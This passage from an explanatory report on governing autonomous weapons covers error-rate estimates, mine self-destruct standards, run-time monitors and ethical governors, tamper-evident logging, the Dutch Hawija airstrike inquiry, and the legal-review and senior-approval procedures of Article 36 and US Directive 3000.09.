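Halving both area and time cuts the risk of wrongful engagements to a quarter, but it probably cuts lawful engagements by about as much. Suppose the munition also meets 0.4 enemy vehicles per square kilometre per hour and recognises 90% of them. The original plan then yields 1.8 lawful engagements and the smaller one 0.45. Flying four of the smaller missions to make up the difference brings wrongful engagements back to 0.1. To improve the ratio of lawful to wrongful engagements, the staff have to leave out places where civilians are common, as in the row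 with the busy road, or use a target description that fits fewer civilian vehicles.

The staff choose the area and time, so they know those inputs almost exactly. They can estimate traffic from aerial pictures, though a count from Tuesday afternoon may be of little use for predicting traffic on Friday night. The misidentification rate is the hardest to know because it depends on the place, the weather, the mix of vehicles and any enemy attempt to deceive the sensors.

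An average rate can also hide a dangerous pattern. If combine harvesters make up 1% of traffic over a year, software that always mistakes them for targets but never mistakes a car for one has an average misidentification rate of 1%. In harvest week, harvesters might make up 30% of traffic, and the original plan would then be expected to produce 3 wrongful engagements instead of 0.1. It also matters whether the supplier quotes the rate per vehicle or per look. A circling munition may look at the same van 20 times, and with an independent 1% chance of error at each look, the chance of at least one error is 18%.

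If the traffic estimate and the misidentification rate could each be wrong by a factor of three, the true answer for the original plan could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.9. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing plans than for declaring one safe. It also can't determine whether an attack is lawful, because the ICRC's standard requires users to ensure that every possible strike complies with the law.

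### A numerical standard for switching off

*Amended Protocol II* sets numerical limits, which is rare for a treaty. They apply to anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter, and to those that troops lay outside fenced and monitored areas. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

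If a force scatters 10,000 such mines, the treaty allows up to 1,000 to fail to self-destruct on time, but no more than 10 to still be dangerous after four months. If 1,000 do fail, the backup can fail in at most 1% of them. The treaty defines the backup as the irreversible exhaustion of a component, such as a battery, that the mine needs in order to work. This kind of backup is reliable because the mine runs out of power without needing any signal or software.

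This rule's structure would suit autonomous weapons well. It sets a deadline and a permitted failure rate, and it requires a second mechanism that works differently from the main one. A ministry could, for example, require that no more than one munition in 100 can still attack a minute after its time limit, and no more than one in 10,000 after its battery should be flat. Showing that a weapon meets these limits would take a very large number of trials.

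The mine standard's time limits would not suit these munitions. Thirty days is far too long for a munition whose staff checked the valley for four hours. A munition in flight also needs somewhere safe to come down, whereas a deactivated mine can stay where it is. The standard covers only weapons that outlast their purpose. A mine that kills a child on its third day can fully comply with it, so a similar rule for munitions would not prevent strikes on the wrong targets during the mission.

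The legal precedent is also narrow, because the protocol sets failure rates only for anti-personnel mines. For other scattered mines, such as anti-vehicle mines, it requires self-destruction or self-neutralisation only "to the extent feasible". CCW states later tried to agree on stricter rules for these mines, but how long the mines may stay active was among the most disputed points. A munition that seeks out vehicles has more in common with these mines than with anti-personnel mines.

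### A simple monitor for a complex machine

Software on board the weapon has to enforce the limits. The software that recognises targets is often a neural network with millions of adjustable values. Engineers cannot check how it would behave in every situation, but they can check a small program that compares the weapon's position with a boundary. A run-time monitor is a simple program of this kind. It blocks any command from the complex software that would break a limit and moves the weapon to a safe state.

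Before the munition dives, the monitor might check that

- the target is inside the boundary and away from every no-strike area;
- the time limit has not passed;
- the quota of engagements is not used up;
- the link is working, if the staff made that a condition; and
- the sensors are delivering plausible readings.

If every check passes, the monitor completes the circuit that arms the warhead. The circuit is open by default, so the warhead stays unarmed if the monitor has no power.

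The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed an arrangement of this kind, called Simplex, in the 1990s. In 2017, the standards body ASTM International published a practice for using such monitors on aircraft whose functions are too complex to verify in full, and revised it in 2021. In the best-known military example, the US Air Force has since 2014 fitted F-16 fighters with a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. It has saved more than ten pilots, which is good evidence that a monitor can work under real conditions, though recognising the ground is much easier than recognising a civilian.

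A 2023 survey led by Kerianne Hobbs of the US Air Force Research Laboratory describes two designs for software that enforces safety limits. One switches to a backup controller when danger is near, and the other changes the original command as little as possible to keep it safe. Small corrections suit steering, where a slightly tighter turn may be enough, but not the decision to attack, which the software can only allow or block.

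The monitor must intervene while the weapon can still turn away before the boundary. Suppose the munition flies at 50 metres per second, takes one second to respond, needs 200 metres to turn away and has a position estimate that may be wrong by 100 metres. The monitor must then order the turn at least 350 metres before the boundary. Checks before take-off and after landing, as in Verdiesen's simulation of the Glass Box method, would not help here.

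A monitor can only check what it can measure independently of the complex software. It can have its own clock and position sensor, but it usually can't identify the target independently. A confidence threshold doesn't solve this, because the confidence figure comes from the software the monitor is supposed to supervise. The dive on the weather radar broke none of the munition's limits, so a monitor would have allowed it unless the staff had loaded the airfield as a no-strike area or made a working link a condition of attack.

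### The ethical governor and the problem of proportionality

An early and more ambitious proposal was the "ethical governor", which the American roboticist Ronald Arkin designed in research for the US Army in the late 2000s. The name comes from the device that limits the speed of a steam engine. Arkin's governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. It turns sensor data into statements about the situation and tests them against rules from the law of war and the rules of engagement. The weapon may use lethal force only if no rule forbids it and at least one rule requires it.

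The governor then searches for a weapon and a release position that keep estimated civilian harm within a limit that rises with the military importance of the target. If it finds none, it does not permit the attack. In one simulation, an unmanned aircraft found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because of the location.

The cemetery rule is the convincing part of the design. A boundary is a list of coordinates, so whether a point lies inside it has one correct answer, and a tester can check this thousands of times. The part that judges proportionality is much weaker, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. The governor could compare them only because people had already given it figures for military importance and acceptable harm. Boulanin and colleagues report that many experts accept statistical tools as an aid to proportionality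 judgements but not as a replacement for them.

The munition's sensors also cannot detect the commander's reasons for an attack. For example, an enemy radar might stand beside a house where three people are asleep. If the helicopters are about to cross the valley, a commander might judge that the advantage of destroying the radar justifies the risk to the house. If the commander cancels the crossing at one o'clock, that advantage may almost disappear, which would make the same attack unlawful. Better sensors would not reveal the difference, because the radar's signal is identical in both cases.

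The staff can still encode a cautious substitute, such as a ban on attacks within 200 metres of any building. People then make the proportionality judgement in advance, for the worst case that the limits allow. This is less precise than judging each attack and rules out some lawful attacks, but engineers can build such limits and inspectors can check them.

### Whether control before launch is enough

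Wood defends control before launch by pointing to weapons that armed forces already use, such as anti-tank mines and long-range artillery, whose users don't direct each effect at the moment it happens. Requiring direct control over every attack would also rule out many of the anti-missile defences that have protected ships and vehicles for years. Wood judges control by whether the use of force follows from human choices that could have changed it in a foreseeable way. People who set the policy a weapon follows have this influence even if they play no part in the firing.

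Wood answers the tracking condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven with the example of a thermostat. Suppose a colleague coming to a meeting needs a warm office because of a medical condition. The thermostat cannot respond to that reason, but it is still under its owner's control. If the owner forgets to turn it up, the owner is at fault. Likewise, a soldier who knows that a weapon confuses bulldozers with tanks, and launches it anyway, remains responsible if it hits a bulldozer.

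The argument applies only to competent users, who know the weapon well enough to foresee and limit its effects. Wood also argues that people who plan an unsupervised attack have to think through the whole engagement in advance, whereas someone who keeps accepting target recommendations from software may stop making decisions at all. This is a fair challenge to approval control, given how the Patriot crews behaved.

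The main objection is that circumstances can change, and without contact with the weapon, nobody can fulfil the legal duty to call off an attack when they do. Boulanin and colleagues therefore conclude that live supervision seems necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings. They add that decisions at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use. An unsupervised weapon also removes the option of mercy, because an operator may hold fire for a reason no programmer thought of, even when the law would allow the attack.

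Wood replies that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, and that longer gaps call for more precautions. This is true, but the difference between a bullet's flight and a four-hour search matters. A soldier who fires a rifle has usually just looked at the target, while the staff who launched the munition at midnight have not looked at the valley since. They also cannot write some changes, such as a cancelled operation, into a target description.

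Unpredictability is a separate problem. The ICRC argues that users of complex swarms and of systems that learn may have only probabilities to go on, and it doubts that a commander could then reasonably anticipate the effects. It compares using a weapon whose output nobody can understand or predict to firing blindly. Wood argues that someone who fires blindly into the air does control the gun, but uses that control negligently and criminally. Both would condemn the shot, so much of this dispute is about what "control" means.

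The practical disagreement is fairly narrow. Boulanin and colleagues accept that supervision might be unnecessary for some weapons aimed at objects, if other limits make the user certain enough that no protected person or object is at risk. Wood accepts that many settings are unsuitable for unsupervised weapons. They differ mainly over the cases in between. Experience with those cases is limited because, according to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now in use are supervised by a human operator who can intervene. The main exception is mines, which have a bad record.

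Wood's argument seems stronger as an account of responsibility than as a way of preventing harm. An inquiry could probably trace the dive on the weather radar to the people who wrote the target description and left the factory setting in place. That would help establish who should answer for it, but would not have prevented the dive.

### What the limits cost

These controls need few operators, and jamming cannot switch off a timer. Their main drawback is inflexibility. If the enemy radar moves 500 metres outside the boundary at one o'clock, the munition cannot attack it, even if the helicopters depend on its destruction and the new position is safe to attack. An enemy who guesses the time limit can also keep the radar off until the limit has passed.

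False stops are easy to underestimate because a monitor makes so many checks. Suppose it checks the munition's position once a second, and each check has an independent one in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm. Over a half-hour mission it makes 1,800 checks, and the chance of finishing without a false alarm is about 17%. To keep false stops to 5% of missions, the chance of a false alarm on each check would have to fall to about one in 35,000.

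Engineers could instead have the monitor wait for three bad readings in a row. This would nearly eliminate false stops if the errors were independent, but a faulty position reading often lasts several seconds, so the improvement would be smaller. Waiting would also add two seconds of delay, or 100 metres of flight, to every genuine stop. The boundary would therefore need a wider margin, which would shrink the search area again.

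Frequent false stops also give users a reason to turn the monitor off. The designers of the F-16 system ranked not interfering with the pilot above preventing crashes, partly because pilots would not tolerate a system that kept taking the controls unnecessarily. A commander who has lost several missions to false alarms may be just as unwilling to tolerate a monitor on a munition. If one person in the unit can disable the monitor or widen its limits without leaving a record, it may be off or too permissive on the missions where it is most needed.

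## Independent monitoring and records of use

A record of who switched off a run-time monitor helps only if someone outside the unit reads it. This outside review belongs in block 2 of the grid while the weapon is in use, and in blocks 6 and 3 afterwards.

### The Glass Box method

Andrea Aler Tubella and colleagues proposed the Glass Box method in *Governance by Glass-Box* (2019). It checks an AI system using only its inputs and outputs, so the same check works on very different kinds of software. In *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (2021), Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum adapted the method to drones and extended it to the people around them, so that a norm can apply to the operator as well as the drone. They treat the drone as a black box because manufacturers often keep their software secret and the people accountable for a flight may not have the training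 to understand the code.

The *interpretation* stage happens before the mission. Everyone involved in the deployment, ideally including lawyers and operators, starts from values such as lawfulness or safety. They turn each value into norms that require or forbid something, and make the norms more specific until each describes something a person could check. Meeting a specific norm "counts as" meeting the more abstract one above it, but only in that context, so a new area or kind of mission needs new norms.

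In the *observation* stage, people or software check whether the flight met each requirement. Some checks have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an officer approved the flight, while others need statistics. Thorough checks can delay the next mission, so the method allows random checks for less important requirements. This stage produces either confirmation that the flight met every requirement or evidence of which one it broke, and a breach should lead to a review.

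One norm in the 2021 paper is that the flight path must not cross a restricted operating zone. In the valley, that zone could be the civilian airfield. The value behind the norm is lawfulness, since flight rules keep drones away from airports. To make the norm checkable, the staff write down the zone's corners and require every recorded position to lie outside the zone. Before take-off, they check that they have the boundary and that the planned path avoids it. After landing, an evaluator compares the path flown with the map. Any crossing goes into the debriefing report, which the staff can use to plan the next flight.

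A poorly written logging requirement can leave a breach unrecorded. A drone that flies at 50 metres per second and logs its position every ten seconds travels 500 metres between entries, so it could cross a corner of a prohibited zone without logging a position inside it. The log also contains only the drone's own estimate of its position. If false satellite signals shifted that estimate, the log could show no breach when one had occurred, and detecting it would require tracking data from ground radar or another independent source.

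Checking the path would not have exposed the strike on the weather radar, because the munition stayed within its limits. The method would catch that error only if it included a requirement on the output, such as "the object hit was an enemy radar", and a person would have to determine from the damage assessment whether that requirement was met.

### What the simulation shows

Verdiesen built a working model of these checks for the 2024 dissertation, using Coloured Petri Nets. A Petri net is a diagram of states and events that a computer can run. Tokens mark the states that currently hold, and an event can happen only when every state leading into it has a token. In the coloured version, the tokens also carry data.

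The pre-flight net first checks for a map and suitable weather. It then checks three criteria: the boundaries of the area of operation, the restricted zone and any electronic warfare threat. If something is missing, the process loops back to request it. Once all the criteria are met, it calculates a flight path, requests approval for the mission and then requests a drone from a pool. After the flight, a second net compares the mission with the same three criteria and, in parallel, with the planned path. Both results go into the debriefing report.

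The model shows that people can set criteria before a flight and check them afterwards without knowing how the drone's software works. This result is modest because the drone in the model carried cameras and no weapons, and nobody could contact it in flight, so the model can neither detect a breach as it happens nor stop one. The norms came from existing Dutch military practice, not from the expert panels on values that Verdiesen also ran.

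No one has validated the model either. The dissertation suggests either having software explore every state the nets can reach or asking drone experts whether the steps match real missions. The software check could be useful to a ministry because it might prove that no route through the process leads to take-off without approval, though it could not prove that a unit under pressure follows the process. Verdiesen and colleagues call the model a "toy example", so their claim that such a process can "guarantee" human oversight seems too strong.

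### A monitor outside the chain of command

The simulated checks leave block 2 empty. Filling it would require a body outside the chain of command to follow missions live, such as an inspectorate that answers to parliament and has a read-only copy of the operator's feed.

An independent inspectorate with the power to stop individual attacks would become a second operator, as short of time as the first, and would later have to judge attacks it had allowed. It would probably be better to let it ground a type of weapon between missions and leave the decision on each attack to the military. Even then, it would need staff around the clock, and jamming that cut off the operator would also cut off the inspectorate.

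Live monitoring by an international body looks much less realistic. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) rejects it as too intrusive because it could impede military action and give an enemy ways to obtain useful information. A national inspectorate with security clearance would avoid some of these risks, though each extra copy of the feed would also need protecting.

Special hardware might one day do part of the monitoring. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that devices designed to verify how data centres use AI chips could be adapted to certain drones. However, if the devices could only verify and not enforce compliance, a state could stop the verification and break its commitments at any time. The arrangement would be stable only if both sides wanted it and could respond in kind to a violation.

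Some monitors work without official access. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that civilian harm rose when the United States introduced AI into its targeting in Somalia, and finds no evidence that the technology reduced harm. Outsiders can find a pattern like this, but they need internal records to determine whether the software, the commanders' choices or the kind of target was responsible.

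### What a log has to contain

*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes questions for lawmakers to ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. Officials can answer such questions about a particular strike only if somebody recorded the relevant details at the time. For the munition in the valley, a usable log would look something like this.

| What an inquiry will ask | What the log needs |
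| --- | --- |
| What had people told the weapon to do? | Target description, area, time limit and lost-link setting, with the name of whoever approved each |
| Had anyone changed it since? | Software version, and every later change with a name and a time |
| What did the weapon detect? | Raw sensor readings as well as the software's label |
| Why did it choose this target? | The confidence score, the other candidates and the result of each limit check |
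| What could the operator have done? | The operator's screen, all messages in both directions and the state of the link |
| Who acted, and when? | Identities of the operator and commander, with each command and its time |
| What was the result? | Time and place of impact, the damage assessment and any later correction |

The log should include the raw sensor readings, because without them investigators have only the software's conclusions, which they need to check. It should also cover targets that the weapon rejected and attacks that the operator refused. Records of completed attacks alone can't show whether operators refuse one proposed attack in ten or one in 10,000.

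*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a similar standard for autonomous AI agents in general. Authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions during and after its work, and the logs should include the plans it rejected. When several agents work together, the operator of the layer that coordinates them is responsible for keeping their logs consistent. For a swarm, that includes synchronising their clocks, because if two clocks differ by three seconds, an inquiry may be unable to tell whether a veto arrived before or after the dive.

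### Sealing the records

A log kept by the unit under investigation is weak evidence if the unit can edit it. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) addresses this problem for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled ones. The two can be physically identical, and a state could turn one into the other by changing the software. Even if armed forces let inspectors examine the software, a state could upload a different version as soon as they left. The paper therefore proposes checking after an attack whether a person had ordered it.

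1. The control station records what the operator saw, a camera view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander.
2. When the operator orders the attack, a device at the station computes a *hash* of this record and stores it with the time. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one bit of the file produces a different code.
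3. The station sends the code and the time to a second device on the weapon. That device also notes when the weapon fires and stores a hash of the weapon's own data.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the codes at regular visits. The state keeps the records themselves, and nobody can reconstruct them from the codes.
5. Later, the inspectors can ask for the record of a particular attack, recompute the hash and see whether it matches.

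The order's timestamp must be earlier than the shot's, or the order cannot have caused the shot. If the station's code is also on the weapon, the two were in contact at the time. Gubrud and Altmann call their devices "glass boxes" because inspectors would know exactly how they work, but the devices are unrelated to the Glass Box method.

A ministry that uses autonomous weapons lawfully could seal different records in the same way, such as the limits its staff approved before launch. This would also protect lower-ranking people, such as an operator whose veto arrived too late. *AUDITA* (2026), which deals with networks of AI agents, builds on an earlier design that gives computers similar protection. The computers sign every message into tamper-evident logs, which can be used to trace a detected fault to the machine responsible and to disprove false accusations against others.

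The seal proves that nobody altered a record after sealing it, but not that the record was true. It also reveals nothing about an attack from a station that the state never registered. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

For a weapon that destroys itself, Altmann suggests sending its data to the control station just before the attack so that the station can store and seal them. The rules for this remain to be worked out, and jamming would block the transmission. A stricter option is to forbid the dive until the station confirms that it has saved the record. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) studies this kind of confirmation for ordinary AI systems, and cautions that logging can support oversight but does not fulfil the duty by itself. For a munition, requiring confirmation would have much the same effect as requiring a working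 link, and commanders could raise the same objection.

### Getting the records to investigators

The Dutch system sends after-action reports to prosecutors and mission reviews to parliament. This design looks strong, and a strike by piloted aircraft shows how it worked in practice. On the night of 2–3 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside blew up, devastating the surrounding district and killing at least 70 civilians.

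Within hours of the Hawija airstrike, the detachment commander telephoned the ministry to warn that civilians might have died. But the commander ticked "no" for suspected civilian harm on the after-action report, having seen no "hard evidence". Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025) explains that this answer kept other accountability procedures from starting. It took journalists four years to prove that the Dutch were responsible. In January 2025, an independent committee led by former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager found that the then defence minister had repeatedly misinformed parliament, according to Dutch News' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025).

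The Dutch Ministry of Defence had told the committee that an F-16's video of the damage, filmed the next morning, no longer existed because someone had recorded over it. The video turned up two months after the committee reported. A search in 2022 had missed it, according to answers to parliament published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate. A second inquiry established that the footage had been in the archives of two air bases all along, filed according to the rules of the time. The inquiry found no sign that anyone had hidden the footage on purpose, and blamed misunderstandings, staff changes, confused terminology and the passage of time. The defence minister reported these findings to parliament in the ministry's *Brief van de minister van Defensie* (2026).

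To solve this problem, the committee needed the right to search the archive itself, or at least an index of its contents. A tamper-evident seal would not have helped, since nobody had altered the video.

According to the same letter, a panel of three outsiders read all 500-plus after-action forms from the first Dutch air campaign against Islamic State and found that only one mentioned suspected civilian casualties. Commanders had consistently reported only what they or an ally could establish as fact. The panel therefore cleared the Hawija commander of fault, while Sorgdrager's committee maintained that the commander should have reported the suspicion. Both conclusions can be reasonable, because the commander followed the usual practice and the practice was bad. A form meant to record suspicions will miss most of the cases that need an investigation if its users report only confirmed facts.

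Autonomous weapons could make civilian harm even less likely to be reported. A pilot may notice something odd and mention it, but if the only record comes from software that labelled the target correct, nobody may have reason to suspect an error. The report on the weapon's use should therefore draw on evidence that did not come from the weapon, such as later aerial pictures or complaints from residents. The Dutch defence ministry has taken steps towards this by opening a contact point for reports of civilian harm and spending a year reviewing allegations with Airwars.

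### From a finding to the next mission's limits

A review makes the next mission safer only if it leads to a change. In Verdiesen's example of the drone that averaged its confidence scores, a finding led to a corrected requirement. In practice, findings often lead to no change, partly because national reviews are separate from international mandates. Different events prompt courts, parliaments, auditors and professional bodies to begin their work, so they have no common deadline. Acting on findings also takes staff and money, which managers may have little incentive to provide. The Hawija forms show a failure at an earlier stage, where the information never enters the feedback loop.

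Verdiesen borrows a checklist from World Bank research on citizen feedback. The checklist covers the feedback's purpose, who gives it and who must act on it, its frequency and process, the tools used, and the institutional setting. Verdiesen would apply it to weapons and have a weapons review committee follow up the findings, but this use is also untested.

The strike on the weather radar would produce at least three findings, each for a different office. The acquisition programme would have to change the factory setting for lost links, the targeting staff narrow the target description, and whoever maintains the no-strike list add the airfield. If the report goes to the ministry as a whole, each office can assume another is dealing with it. Each finding needs a named owner and a deadline, and the setting at fault should stay out of use until the owner has replied.

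The speed of a review matters because the weapon stays in service while it is under way. A unit that flies ten missions a week will fly 60 during a six-week inquiry, all with the same fault. But a hasty correction can also be dangerous, as the Patriot units' improvised launcher procedure showed in 2003. A temporary ban on a setting is usually safer than a new procedure that nobody has tested.

### Secrecy, storage and who appoints the monitor

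Secrecy is the hardest problem to reduce. When the Hawija footage surfaced, officials weighed its release against the risk of revealing how F-16s operate, since partner countries still fly them. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Nota F-16 videobeelden Hawija en missie-archivering* (2025) advised showing members of parliament one video of the attack with the operational data removed. Logs from an autonomous weapon are even more sensitive, because an enemy who learned what the software accepts as a target could work out how to deceive it. Investigators with security clearance can see such material when the public can't, and delaying access also helps. Altmann expects treaty inspectors to wait some months for a record, though probably not much more than a year. A delay of that length protects operations, but a fault that the record would reveal could recur on missions flown before inspectors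 see it.

Video of attacks is fairly cheap to store. Two minutes of video around an attack, at five megabits per second, take up 75 megabytes. A force making 5,000 attacks a month would need 375 gigabytes of storage a month, or 45 terabytes over ten years. Recording four-hour flights in full would take 120 times as much, so it makes sense to record only the minutes around each attack in full and the rest in less detail. Altmann considers the extra cost of sealing negligible compared with the cost of the weapons. This seems right for large drones but less certain for small ones bought by the thousand, because even a camera and a better radio may add noticeably to their price.

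Treaty inspectors would also have to choose which attacks to examine. Altmann would let them pick at random or respond to signs such as reactions too quick for a human. Relying on accusations alone would be risky. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows states to demand "challenge inspections", but none has ever taken place, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Inspectors can select attacks at random without anyone making an accusation. If 20 of a state's 1,000 attacks in a year lacked a human order, a random sample of 50 would have a nearly two-thirds chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 150 would have about a 96% chance. These figures assume that the inspectors have a complete list of attacks.

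A national monitor's independence depends largely on who appoints it and what it can do without permission. If the defence minister chooses its head, sets its budget and decides which files it sees, the monitor may be independent only in name. Appointment by parliament for a fixed term and the right to enter archives would both help. The monitor should also be free to announce that the ministry has refused it access, even when it can't reveal what it was looking for.

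### Whether the prospect of scrutiny changes conduct

A record cannot stop an attack in progress, so no log would have saved the weather radar. Supporters of records reply that people take more care when they expect someone to check their work. Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that the prospect of later detection should be enough to deter states from using banned weapons. The argument is reasonable, but they offer no data for it.

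The threat of an inquiry can affect only the people who build the munition, set its limits and launch it. That could still matter, because an officer who had to sign by name for the munition's lost-link setting might well have noticed the problem.

The Dutch experience gives only limited support. Commanders knew that their after-action forms went to prosecutors, and almost none of the forms mentioned civilian harm. Some of those strikes may have harmed nobody, but scrutiny may also have made people careful about what they wrote. Public exposure did change the ministry. Since 2020, it has had to tell parliament within a week when it opens an internal investigation into suspected civilian casualties, and it has done so for a 2016 strike in Mosul. This is evidence that exposure can improve reporting, but not that it prevents wrongful engagements. An armed force could test for that effect by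 introducing sealed logs in randomly chosen units first, then comparing how carefully those units and the others set their limits.

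## Legal reviews, senior approval and purchase conditions

Records expose a fault only after a unit has used the weapon. Legal reviews, approval by senior officials and purchase terms let a state look for the same fault earlier, while the design is still cheap to change. These controls belong in block 1 of the grid. Suppliers sometimes add their own restrictions, and in 2026 an American AI company's attempt to keep two of its restrictions led to lawsuits in two federal courts.

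### What a weapons review decides

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review, usually through lawyers in its defence ministry or armed forces. No international body checks the result, and the state does not have to publish it. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but by the usual estimates only about 20 have a known procedure for reviewing new weapons. A state without one may rely on the seller's review, which is a poor substitute if the seller assumed the weapon would be used in different conditions.

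The words "some or all" allow reviewers to find a weapon lawful in some circumstances and unlawful in others. They would probably see nothing unlawful in a munition that homes in on radars, but might conclude that it is lawful over open sea and not in a valley where civilian radars send similar signals. A finding of "lawful" without such a condition would not have protected the weather radar. Conditions of this kind are the most useful thing a review can produce, provided they reach the staff who write the target description.

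Reviewers judge the use that the state expects at the time, and they do not have to foresee every misuse. This limit is sensible, since people can misuse any weapon, but it weakens the review more when the weapon is autonomous. A rifle that passed its review for use in the desert works the same way in a town, but target-recognition software may not. The review also needs a rare mix of people: a lawyer who understands error rates, an engineer who can explain them and an officer who knows how units will use the weapon in practice.

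### Repeating the review when the weapon changes

A review covers one version of the weapon. If the weapon keeps learning after activation, reviewers cannot know what they are approving. Ordinary software updates are a more common problem. A supplier may retrain the recognition software every month, and a new version can make mistakes that the old one did not, even if its average accuracy has improved.

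Small changes also add up. If ten updates each raise the misidentification rate by a tenth, no single increase looks alarming, but the final rate is about 2.6 times the one the reviewers accepted. Testers should therefore compare each update with the last version that passed a review, rather than with the update before it.

The usual remedy is to repeat the review after defined changes. Under Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, a weapon needs new senior approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so "substantially" that it falls outside the earlier approval. "Substantially" is open to argument, and the people arguing usually want the update to go ahead. A ministry could write triggers that are easier to check, such as these invented ones for the radar-hunting munition.

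| What changes | Trigger for a new review |
| --- | --- |
| Software | A misidentification rate more than 20% above that of the last reviewed version, on the same tests |
| Targets | Any type of transmitter that is not on the approved list |
| Place | A region where nobody has surveyed the civilian transmitters |
| Settings | Any change in what the munition does without a link |
| Enemy conduct | Evidence that the enemy is imitating civilian signals |
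| Results | One wrongful engagement |
| Time | Twelve months since the last review |

Triggers also keep the workload manageable. Suppose a force has 30 types of weapon and updates each one monthly, for a total of 360 updates a year. If every update needed a full review of ten working days, the force would need about 16 full-time reviewers. Two or three could do the work if each update were first screened for half a day and only one in twelve went on to full review.

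The drawback of screening updates is that the screener decides which ones get a full review. A supplier or programme manager who does the screening has an incentive to call a change minor, because a full review delays the update. It would be safer to have someone outside the programme do the screening, and to send a small random sample of "minor" updates for full review.

### The American procedure

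The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires the armed services to ensure a legal review whenever they intend to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review.

1. The service that wants the weapon works out whether it is exempt. Purchasing rules are supposed to make officials document any exemption, once before formal development and again before fielding, which means issuing the weapon to units.
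2. If the weapon is not exempt, three officials must approve it before formal development. They are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer.
3. The service develops and tests the weapon and prepares training for its operators.
4. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time together with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.
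5. If the weapon later changes substantially, it needs both approvals again.

At the first approval, officials can judge only a design and a plan for testing it, but they should have test results by the second. The weapon has to work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It has to finish each engagement within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or request the operator's input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, and the relevant staff must be able to audit its technology and data sources.

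Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
- weapons under veto control that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only objects;
- weapons under veto control that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by targeting only objects; and
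- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

The munition in the valley would need the review, because it is under veto control but isn't defending anything. A version that could attack only with an operator's consent would be exempt, but a version that offered both consent and veto settings would still need the review. A Bullfrog gun under veto control would probably be exempt too if it defended a base by shooting down drones.

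It is less certain that the officials would have noticed the munition's fault. The munition stayed within its time and area limits, so it would have met that standard. They would have found the fault only if somebody had asked what the munition does without a link, or had cut the link during a test.

The directive covers only weapon systems, which presumably leaves out software that only recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that this software has become part of the weapon, and that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. The Minab strike is a good argument for at least reviewing such software, since people reportedly approved striking a school that was on an AI-generated target list. It is harder to say whether the software needs the same three signatures as a munition, because a targeting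 network changes far more often.

Officials can also waive the senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticizes the waiver for "urgent military need" as a loophole, and quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019, seven years after the policy began, that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Nobody may have proposed a weapon autonomous enough to need it, or the exemptions may have covered everything anyone wanted to build. In both cases, the review had not yet stopped or changed any weapon, so its record up to then is weak evidence that it works.

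The 2023 revision mainly clarified the review process. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that a flowchart and a new working group had turned a vague process into one that programmes could follow, without major new limits on what they could develop. This clarity may be more valuable than it sounds, since developers tend to avoid a review when they don't know how to pass it.

Sweden, like the United States, began reviewing weapons in 1974, before the protocol existed. A government-appointed delegation with legal, military, medical and technical expertise examines weapons projects. If it finds a legal problem, it can press the agency concerned to redesign the weapon, restrict its use or consider another one. The Swedish approach brings more kinds of expertise to the legal question and makes the reviewers somewhat more independent of the programme. In the American senior review, named officials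 with power over budgets sign the decision, but those officials also want the weapons. A ministry could reasonably use both approaches by sending an expert panel's written opinion to the officials who sign.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The January 2023 version of the policy was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises American lawmakers. On 5 June, the White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, so the deadline was 3 September. CSIS reports that the memorandum also requires a review every year after that. Readers who rely on the procedure above may need to check whether a new version has replaced it.

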